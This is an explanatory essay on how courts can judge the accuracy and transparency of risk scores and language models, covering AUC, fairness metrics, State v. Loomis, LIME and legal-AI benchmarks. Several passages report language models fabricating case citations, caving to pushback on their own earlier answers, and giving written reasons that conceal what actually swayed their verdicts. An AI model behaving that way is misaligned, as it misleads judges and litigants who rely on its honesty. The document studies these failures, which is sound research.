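Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and 200 of them miss a court date. A tool had flagged 300 of the 1,000 as high risk, and 120 of those 300 miss court.

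| | Missed court | Came to court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the narrow statistical sense, accuracy is the share of predictions that come true. The tool was right about the 120 flagged people who missed court and the 620 unflagged people who came, so its accuracy is 74%. A rule that flags nobody is right about all 800 people who came, so its accuracy is 80%. The rule scores higher, but only the tool helps the judge see who is more likely to miss court, since 40% of the people it flagged did so, compared with about 11% of the rest.

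The false positive rate is the share of people flagged by the tool among those who came to court, which is 180 of 800, or 22.5%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who came to court, which is 180 of 300, or 60%. A defendant who fully intends to come back cares about the 22.5% because that is his chance of being flagged anyway, while a judge looking at a flagged defendant needs the 60%.

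All these figures depend on where the tool draws the line between high and low risk. The usual measure that avoids this is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which describes how well a score ranks people. Pick one person at random from those who missed court and one from those who came. The AUC is the probability that the first had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect score 1. If the flag is the only score, the AUC in this example is

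$$0.6 \times 0.775 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.6 \times 0.225 + 0.4 \times 0.775) \approx 0.69,$$

where 0.6 is the share of the missing whom the tool flagged and 0.775 the share of the others whom it did not.

The AUC ignores the probabilities that a tool assigns, except for their order. If this tool assigned a 40% risk to flagged defendants and 11% to the others, its score would be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities match what happens. If it assigned 80% and 22%, the ranking and the AUC would be the same, but the judge would think that most flagged defendants were going to disappear.

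If the judge knows nothing else about a flagged defendant, she should put his risk of missing court at 40%, twice the average. He is still more likely to come than not, and the flag cannot show whether he is more like the 120 who missed court or the 180 who came. If she learns that he has just moved in with a sister who will drive him to court, she has a reason to go below 40%, though the table does not show how far. The 40% estimate also holds only if her defendants resemble the 1,000 in the table.

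The judge also can't decide what to do from the table alone. Detaining everyone flagged would prevent 120 missed dates but would also jail 180 people who would have come to court, and 80 other people would still miss their dates. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a missed date is compared with weeks in jail.

### How well real instruments rank people

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the imaginary tool above is fairly typical.

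*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviews 36 studies of 11 tools, covering 597,665 people. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Tools tended to look better in small studies and in studies co-written by their developers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the full range, including small studies, was 0.42 to 0.82. A tool with an AUC of 0.42 ranks people less accurately than a coin toss would.

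The two reviews report similar numbers but describe them differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the accuracy of pretrial tools "acceptable", while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing tools "poor to moderate". Most of the sentencing studies did not report calibration, so a judge who sees a percentage often cannot tell whether it is right.

Whether an AUC of 0.70 is good enough depends partly on how well people predict without the tool. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) puts the accuracy of COMPAS at around 65% and notes that people with no expertise in criminal justice do about as well. That comparison comes from an experiment in which participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that people did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. Judges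 at bail hearings don't get it either.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

These studies compare predictions with official records, but rearrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Police never hear about many offences, and they make more arrests where they patrol more, so two people who behave the same way can end up with different records. Missed court dates are a better test because the court sees them directly.

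Detention creates another gap, because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have come to court. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge detains 40 and releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) miss court. An analyst can't safely assume the same rate for the detained, because it depends on how the judge chose them. The rate is much higher if she detained people who had told her they were leaving the state, but it may well be 20% if she went by something unrelated to missing court, such as posture. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only the people a judge selects for release have a recorded outcome, or label.

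Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of bail decisions in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around part of this problem. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let an algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers can compare how the two groups behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to simulate outcomes under different assumptions about what the judges had seen in those defendants.

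The setting also helped, because the law allowed these judges to consider only the defendant's risk, so a decision to jail was close to a prediction. A sentencing decision would not have been close to a prediction, because judges also weigh retribution and deterrence at sentencing.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mostly meant missing court. The algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

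The judges' decisions suggest why there was so much room for improvement. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people, but they drew the extra people from all levels of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people with minor charges and to treat low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did, presumably because it had learned their general habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

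However, a judge who jails low-risk people may predict risk well but care more than others about preventing any missed court date. The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved on the judges' own decisions. Whether letting it decide every case was also an improvement depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

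In both studies, the researchers tested algorithms they had built for the purpose. But in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges working without it did. Kleinberg's findings show what a good algorithm could do, but they are not evidence that the score a particular court uses is accurate.

### Accuracy for different groups

A tool can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another. Suppose the 1,000 defendants belong to two groups of 500, and people in group A miss court more often.

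| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Flagged by the tool | 225 | 75 |
| Flagged people who missed court | 90 of 225 (40%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| People who came to court but whom the tool had flagged | 135 of 350 (39%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |

Flagged people in both groups have a 40% risk of missing court, so the tool passes a test that statisticians call predictive parity. But among people who would have come to court, those in group A are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The tool therefore fails equalised odds, a test that requires equal error rates across groups. If groups differ in how often they miss court, no tool can pass both tests unless it predicts perfectly.

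In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the risk assessment tool COMPAS had misclassified Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, defended it on the ground of predictive parity, meaning that Black and white defendants labeled higher risk reoffended at similar rates. Both claims could be right because they measured different things.

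Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject some researchers' conclusion that evening out the error rates must reduce accuracy, and therefore public safety. They argue that the supposed loss is measured against rearrest data, which exaggerate the difference between Black and white defendants because of how police work. A model that fits those data less closely may be no worse at predicting actual crime, and could even be better at predicting violence. Their argument undermines the claim that fairness causes a known loss of accuracy and safety. Showing that there is no loss is harder because, as they acknowledge, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes.

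### Accuracy when no outcome can settle it

Researchers can check a prediction that a defendant will appear in court against what the defendant does, but they have no such outcome for a legal ruling. To test whether a language model decides cases correctly, they need another standard. One option is to run an experiment in which they fix the right answer in advance.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to repeat an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed to reversal. Some read that the defendant deeply regretted the war's violence, and others that he had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, but the experimenters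 considered the defendant's attitude irrelevant.

GPT-4o's decisions followed the precedent regardless of sympathy for the defendant, while the judges' decisions varied with sympathy and did not follow the precedent. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did. GPT-4o behaved more like the law students in a later version of the experiment. The comparison is not quite even, because the trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so it used its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The precedent was also only persuasive, so the judges were free to reject it. Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as relevant to the defendant's intent.

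A second experiment, which *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated with GPT-5, concerned a car accident. The victim's pain and other non-economic losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the award depended on which state's law applied. Half of the cases were set in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the place of the accident. The other half were set in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived. The 61 federal judges in the original study followed the law 52% of the time.

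| Who decided | Released | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | – | 52% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both scored 50%, but GPT-4.1's errors were systematic rather than random. It was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have measured its accuracy as 100%.

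The judges may have been wrong less often than the 52% suggests. They chose Nebraska, the state without a cap, in 69% of cases, although the law as the experimenters understood it required this in only 54%. Some may have misread the facts, since they had 50 minutes and no clerks. Others may have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's damages by two thirds. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard may have allowed judges to act on that view, in which case some of the "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion. This defence does not cover the judges who departed from Wyoming's rule, which left them no such discretion.

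Researchers can also compare a model's answers with what real courts decided. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) did this for Thai law with models from as recently as November 2026. When the models received the sections of law that the court had relied on, commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and models with freely downloadable weights did so in 39% to 79%. When models had to find the law themselves, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 7.78 out of 10 on the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination, which also grades the reasoning. Agreeing with a court is not the same as being right, because a model loses marks if it avoids a mistake that the court made.

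### How easily an AI judge is persuaded

Neither method works for questions on which good judges disagree. Researchers can still check whether a model's answer depends on things that should not matter, such as which side has the better advocate or speaks first.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Then 20 set-ups of various models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from autumn 2025, acted as the judge. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so if the quality of advocacy made no difference, each should have won about half the time. When two advocates met $n$ times and won $m_1$ and $m_2$ of those contests, the judge's persuadability was

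$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

If one advocate won 75 contests out of 100, for example, $p_2$ was 0.25.

Every AI judge was persuadable to some degree. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won on average between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this is desirable, because judges should respond to good arguments. Legal content also seems to have mattered, not only style. When an advocate that was given the arguments from the real case faced a copy that was not, the informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins.

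The effect of argument order is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and changed nothing else, the winner changed in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5-nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning, it changed in 58%. That model had seemed hard to persuade in the main experiment, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

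Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. In its more thorough setting, it abandoned its original conclusion in 11% of trials when it received the case afresh with an argument for the other side, but in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. A judge who argues with a chatbot to test its view may therefore get agreement instead of a second opinion.

Suttle and Lillis did not give human judges the same test, so their results do not show that people would do better. Two law graduates who compared pairs of the arguments agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

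### Citations to cases that do not exist

Some parts of a legal text do have a right answer, and anyone with a database can check whether a cited case exists. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations to American cases. About 25% were false in the earliest models. The rate fell to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures include cases that do not exist or whose name and reference do not match, but not real cases that fail to support the point they are cited for.

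The results for Thai law a year later were very different. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes from memory and that all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940, but a small open model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

The best models of late 2026 can thus cite statutes from memory and invent almost none. This does not show how often they would invent American cases, because cases far outnumber the sections of a country's statutes and most are much more obscure. A real citation can also be the wrong one. Even when commercial models could search the law, between 39% and 64% of the sections they cited were not among those the court had relied on, though many of these were related.

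Products that search a legal database before answering also make errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools of this kind gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most such errors are found in parties' filings, though some judges have had to withdraw their own orders. The tracker does not show that models are getting worse, because far more people now use them for legal work.

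Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, and GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of them. It found only about half of the wrong page references, and it raised many false alarms, so someone still has to look up what it flags.

### Whether accuracy is enough

People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it was effective. A defender of accuracy can argue that judges have the same reason to use a risk score they can't explain. If independent tests show that the score predicts better than judges do, a judge who ignores it will jail more defendants who would have returned to court, or release more who won't. Kleinberg estimates that a good algorithm could have kept up to four in ten jailed defendants out of jail with no increase in crime. Those defendants have more reason to care about staying out of jail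 than about whether the judge could explain the score.

This is a strong argument for using an accurate tool, but it doesn't show that a defendant should accept what the tool implies about him. His record may show that he missed a court date but not that he was in hospital that day. Defenders of the tool can rightly reply that a judge's own impression is also a generalisation, drawn from fewer cases and never tested, so the objection is no reason to prefer hunches to scores. But it is a reason to ask whether this defendant differs from the people in the data, which the tool's average accuracy can't show.

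People also have to agree on what the tool should be accurate about. GPT-5's perfect record in the car accident case is excellent to someone who thinks judges should apply the law as written, but someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules will notice that the model cut an injured woman's damages by $500,000 whenever the rules led to that result. Posner and Saran leave open which of them is right. The same problem affects a score that predicts rearrest, because a defendant who believes that the police target his neighbourhood will not be reassured that the score predicts arrests very well.

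Finally, a tool that was accurate when researchers tested it may not be accurate now. Suppose the court with the 1,000 defendants starts sending text reminders, and missed dates fall by half in every group. The tool still ranks people almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.67 instead of 0.69. But only 20% of flagged defendants now miss court, and a judge who still assumes the rate is 40% will detain people for a risk they no longer pose.

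The law changes as well. In 2014 the Thai Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to her dead sister's social security payment because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. The statute was rewritten in 2015 to include them, so a model that uses today's text gets the 2014 case wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that has since changed. When they gave models the current text instead of the old text, the average score fell by 0.45 points out of 10 in cases where the change affected the relevant rule. The models still cited nearly the same sections, so checking only the citations would have missed most of the decline.

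Language models change faster than defendants or statutes. About one in 80 case citations from the free version of ChatGPT was false in mid-2024, but by late 2025 one in 15 was. A court that approved it in mid-2024 and kept using it would have known about the increase only if someone had repeated the test.

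## Interpretability as a source of trust

A court that trusts a tool for its accuracy depends on test results, which may be out of date or come from another county. Interpretability lets the judge check what the score is based on in the case before her. If she can see that a high score rests mainly on a pending charge, and the prosecutor dropped that charge this morning, she knows to discount the score.

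People who call for "transparent" AI in court can mean several things, and a tool may have one kind of transparency without the others.

### Four kinds of transparency

Access to a model means people outside the company that made it can inspect its inputs, weights and training data. An interpretable model is one that a person can follow from input to output. If a model is too complex to follow, another program can explain a particular output afterwards by estimating what drove it. Legal reasons connect the facts of a case to a rule and show why the law supports the decision.

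| | PSA score | COMPAS pretrial score | Judgment drafted by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Yes, the point tables are public | Partial, because only licensed users and stakeholders get the weights | Usually none |
| Simple enough to follow | Yes, with pencil and paper | Yes, for anyone who has the weights | No |
| Explanation made afterwards | Unnecessary | Only a guess, without the weights | Easy to get, but possibly untrue |
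| Legal reasons | None | None | Pages of them |

It is easy to confuse having access to a model with being able to understand it. The COMPAS pretrial scale is a weighted sum of eight inputs. A defence lawyer could work through it in minutes if she had the weights, but the vendor chose to keep them secret. Some language models have published weights, but a lawyer wouldn't learn why the model rated a witness as unconvincing by reading billions of numbers.

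Courts that use commercial language models mostly get neither. Sargeant found that general-purpose commercial models dominate in the UK's justice system, and that outsiders cannot inspect their weights, training data or design. Outsiders can still test how such a model behaves, for instance by giving it the same file twice, with the parties' names swapped the second time.

A model produces the reasons in a drafted judgment the same way it produces everything else, as likely text. They may therefore describe a line of thought that nobody followed, even though they can make the judgment look like the most transparent of the three. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, cites this case and argues that fluent fabrication hides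 how an output came about, while over-reliance makes readers less likely to ask. Anyone can check an invented quotation by looking it up. It is much harder to notice that sound, correctly cited reasoning had nothing to do with why the model favoured one side.

### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known dispute over a secret score is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. On appeal, Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced based on accurate information. He could not tell whether the scores were accurate, because Northpointe treated the calculation as a trade secret.

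The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the information behind them, which came from his own answers and from public records. But the court barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required presentence reports to carry warnings for judges, including that the tool's calculation is secret and that some studies had raised questions about how it classified minority defendants.

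The court's reasoning covers only half of a weighted sum. Loomis could check the facts about himself, the $x$'s, but not the weights, the $w$'s. If one fact is wrong, the raw score is off by

$$w_i \times (\text{recorded value} - \text{true value}),$$

and without $w_i$ nobody can tell whether the mistake is trivial or accounts for the whole result. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, ran into this problem. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that a parole board had refused to release him after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but could not show how much it had changed the score.

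The warnings don't solve this, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable does not learn whether it is too high or too low for this defendant. The rule about independent reasons is also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and an appeals court cannot test that.

In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) trace American courts' caution about AI partly to their early experience with risk assessment tools. In *Loomis*, though, the trouble came from a trade secret, not the technology's complexity. Northpointe could have ended the dispute over secrecy by publishing the tool's weights.

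### How an explanation made afterwards works

Publishing the weights does not help much when a model is too complex to follow. One common method for explaining such models is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many small changes to a person's data and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model to the results and lists the inputs that mattered most.

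The list can mislead even when every number behind it is right. Suppose a complex model estimates a defendant's risk of missing court at 62%. He has a pending charge and one earlier missed court date, and an analyst tries removing them from his record.

| Record given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Pending charge and missed date | 62% |
| Missed date only | 45% |
| Pending charge only | 47% |
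| Neither | 43% |

If the analyst removes the pending charge first, the risk falls by 17 points, and removing the missed date then lowers it by only 2 more. If she removes the missed date first, it accounts for 15 points and the pending charge for 4. Both explanations fit the model's outputs exactly, but a defence lawyer who reads the first will probably not challenge the missed date. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) reports that computer scientists call this the Rashomon effect, in which one opaque model can produce many plausible explanations that contradict each other.

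Researchers distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes what drove the output, from one that is only plausible. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models can't be perfectly faithful. If a simple explanation matched the complex model in every case, a court could use the explanation instead. She prefers to call these explanations approximations. An approximation that is good enough for most defendants may still be wrong for the one in court.

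### Causes and justifications

Even a faithful explanation of a score may not legally justify a decision. The 22-year-old shoplifter in the earlier PSA example got 2 of his 7 new-arrest points because he was under 23. That explanation is faithful, and the points may well improve the prediction. But a judge who gave him a longer sentence for being 22 would be acting strangely, since courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. A bail judge may consider risk, but she still has to explain why the law allows detention at this level of risk and why a text reminder would not be enough.

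Loomis similarly objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court answered that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. Accuracy is a reason to include sex in the prediction, but it does not make being a man a reason for prison.

A good justification may hide what drove the decision. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, sympathy for the defendant swayed the human judges, but they did not mention it in their written reasons. GPT-4o did the same in one reframed version of the test.

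*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a way to detect unfaithful reasons in language models that choose the better of two texts. The researchers attached irrelevant labels to the texts, such as a date or a type of author, then swapped them and recorded how far the verdicts shifted and whether the model acknowledged the label in its reasons. If the verdicts shift and the model does not acknowledge the label, its reasons are unfaithful. With creative writing, GPT-4o chose the first text 16 percentage points more often when it was labelled "new" and the other "old" than when the labels were swapped. For a Gemini model, the difference was 4 points. These models were grading texts, not deciding cases, but a judge who asks a chatbot which side's written argument is stronger is setting it a similar task, and an eminent lawyer's name at the top might shift its verdict in the same way.

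The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Nobody knows what goes on in a judge's head, and her upbringing or mood may affect her decisions more than she admits. Since parties have to settle for contesting the reasons she gives, they argued, a plausible explanation of a machine's output should be enough too.

This argument is persuasive about legal reasons, because an appeal court can correct a misreading of the law whatever caused it, but less so about faults in a tool. If a score is too high because a clerk entered someone else's conviction, a plausible story about the defendant's age will not help anyone find the mistake. A judge who gives a reason also takes responsibility for it, and a lawyer can quote it back to her in the next case, whereas a language model may give different reasons the next time someone asks.

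### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A judge needs an explanation mainly to combine the tool's output with what she knows herself. She has to know which facts the tool has already counted. Otherwise she may see a high score, notice a pending charge and raise her estimate further, even though the charge is the reason the score is high. A list of inputs and their weights is more useful for this than a prose explanation.

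A party needs an explanation to contest an input, output or decision before someone who can change it. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, which describe how a system works, from specific ones, which show how it reached a particular output. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, comes with only a general explanation. A litigant could use that explanation to argue that the court shouldn't rely on ADELE at all, but not to find out what went wrong in his own case. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to sort cases by legal merit, gives specific reasons for each result, though they may not reflect how the system actually reached it.

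A simple public score gives a party an explanation that is both specific and faithful. Suppose the missed court date on the shoplifter's record belongs to another man with the same name. The shoplifter's lawyer can subtract 2 points from the total for failure to appear and 1 from the total for new arrest, and show the judge within a minute that the scores should be 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 5.

Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that the kind of explanation a party should get depends on why being able to contest a decision matters. If the purpose is to correct errors, an unfaithful explanation is nearly useless, because the party may spend the hearing attacking a factor that hardly counted. If the purpose is to respect the party as someone who can answer back, a plausible explanation might be enough. They do not want to rely on respect alone, because a friendly but false explanation could leave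 people feeling fairly treated while the errors continue. They conclude that explanations should be specific, faithful and understandable to the litigant, even if this sometimes reduces accuracy. European law gives some people a right to an explanation but largely leaves open what kind.

One objection is that most litigants could not use a faithful explanation, because neither they nor their lawyers are computer scientists. Metikoš and van Domselaar take this seriously, and point out that a company under investigation for fraud can hire experts while a person disputing a benefits decision usually cannot. The objection is strongest for complex models. A public defender can challenge a PSA score without an expert, because calculating it only requires adding small numbers.

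An appeal court reviews the judge's reasons, so it has to know what the judge saw and how she interpreted it. A faithful account of how COMPAS weighted Loomis's answers would not have shown the Wisconsin Supreme Court how much the score had influenced his judge.

### Accuracy against transparency

Morin-Martel argues that when accuracy and transparency conflict, courts that want people to see their judges as trustworthy should choose accuracy. His example is the bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built. It averages many decision trees, each fitted with extra attention to the cases that earlier trees predicted worst. The resulting model is hard for anyone to follow, but it predicted better than logistic regression, a simpler method that uses a weighted sum.

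Morin-Martel's main evidence about trust is a 2018 survey by A. J. Wang. Between 65.6% and 69.7% of respondents preferred an algorithm's decisions to a human's when the algorithm was more accurate. When choosing between a transparent algorithm and a more accurate opaque one, 63.4% chose the opaque one. He also cites a 2022 experiment by Andrew Bell and colleagues, in which some people were worse at explaining what a complex interpretable model was doing than what an opaque model was doing when it came with an explanation. He reasons that if interpretable models do not reliably help people understand, courts should hesitate to give up accuracy for them.

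He anticipates the objection that these respondents merely tolerated opaque algorithms for their better results and did not trust them. He thinks tolerating an algorithm for its results is hard to separate from trusting it, because studies find that people trust an algorithm more the better it performs. He expects that publishing the audits he proposes would make judges seem more trustworthy if the results are good. His claim is only about how trustworthy judges appear. He accepts that transparency may matter for other reasons, and thinks there are strong ethical grounds for refusing secret tools like COMPAS.

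The survey is weaker support than it looks. Respondents took it as given that the opaque algorithm was more accurate, but a defendant has to rely on someone else's claim that it is. Even with that assumption, well over a third of respondents did not choose the opaque algorithm.

Rudin denies that courts usually face this choice. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age and convictions, she argues, a carefully built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one. Her best-known example is a set of rules that a computer derived from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person

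- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred inputs.

People with no expertise have done about as well as COMPAS, so the fact that the rules match it doesn't show that an interpretable model could match the best opaque one. Kleinberg's comparison with logistic regression doesn't rule this out, because logistic regression is only one interpretable method and perhaps not the best. A court can test this by building both kinds of model from its own records, though Rudin accepts that the interpretable one may cost more to develop. Her argument also offers little help with language models, because no simple model can summarise a file. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that a strict requirement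 of interpretability might keep language models out of legal proceedings.

If there is a real loss of accuracy, contestation can make up for some of it. Suppose an interpretable tool is right about 70% of defendants when their records are correct, but 10% of records contain a serious error, and any tool is right about only half of those people. If lawyers find and correct half of the errors, the tool is right in

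$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 69\%$$

of cases. An opaque tool whose errors nobody corrects would have to be right about 71.1% of people with correct records to do equally well. So in this example, contestation makes up for a gap of about one percentage point, and less than that if lawyers can also check the opaque tool's inputs. Anyone who wants courts to accept a much larger loss has to argue that a party is entitled to answer the case against him even when his answer makes no difference on average.

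### Explanations and agreement

Explanations might also earn trust by helping people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The experiments give limited support for this.

Kahr and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, asked participants to estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The four groups differed in whether the AI was more or less accurate and whether its explanations were human-like. The researchers measured stated trust, which participants reported themselves, and behavioural trust, which is how far participants followed the advice and so is closer to reliance. Trust was significantly higher when the AI was accurate, and in that condition stated trust grew over the course of the cases and behavioural trust did not decline. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they increased trust in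 the accurate AI.

This is fairly good news, because the explanations increased trust only in the AI that deserved more of it. But even an accurate AI sometimes gives bad advice, and a judge has to notice when it does. An explanation that makes people trust the AI more in general could lead them to accept its bad advice too.

In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people tasks that included questions from the American law school entrance test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In another 2021 experiment, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked did not follow it more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

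*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of explanations and feedback. Its 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. Some participants also saw which factors influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each prediction what the couple had decided. Explanations did not reliably increase how much people followed the AI, but feedback did.

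Even so, feedback improved people's predictions only a little. It led some participants to move past the AI's estimate and others to move away from it, especially after following advice that turned out worse than their own first guess. Speed dating is very different from bail, but judges at bail hearings rarely get even this imperfect feedback.

Whether explanations help may depend on the user's expertise. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin that tested four types of explanation. None helped people who knew little about the subject to trust the AI appropriately, though two modestly helped people who knew more. Judges know a great deal about law and procedure, but that may not help them assess a prediction about rearrest.

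### Reasons written after the decision

A language model that drafts a judgment explains the judge's decision rather than its own. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen, China, which they think may have been the first in the world to generate judgments systematically in this way. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect courts to keep this order however good the models become, because judges remain accountable for the result.

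Because the judge decides before the model writes anything, she can't simply adopt its answer. But she also gets no independent answer that might differ from hers. Suppose a judge reads a file quickly and decides that a tenant damaged a flat, overlooking a dated photograph that shows the damage before the tenant moved in. She asks the model for reasons to hold the tenant liable, and it produces three orderly pages based on the landlord's invoice and a neighbour's statement. Nothing in them prompts her to look at the photograph, and her decision now looks better supported than when she made it.

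The draft is hardly any evidence that she was right, because the model could have written a good one for the tenant too. Suppose it writes convincing reasons for 95% of correct decisions and 90% of wrong ones. If the judge was 70% sure before she read a convincing draft, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.90} \approx 71\%.$$

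But the judge may treat the draft as if a careful colleague had looked at the case and agreed with her. If such a colleague would agree with a correct decision three times as often as with a wrong one, the judge will feel 87.5% sure that her decision is correct.

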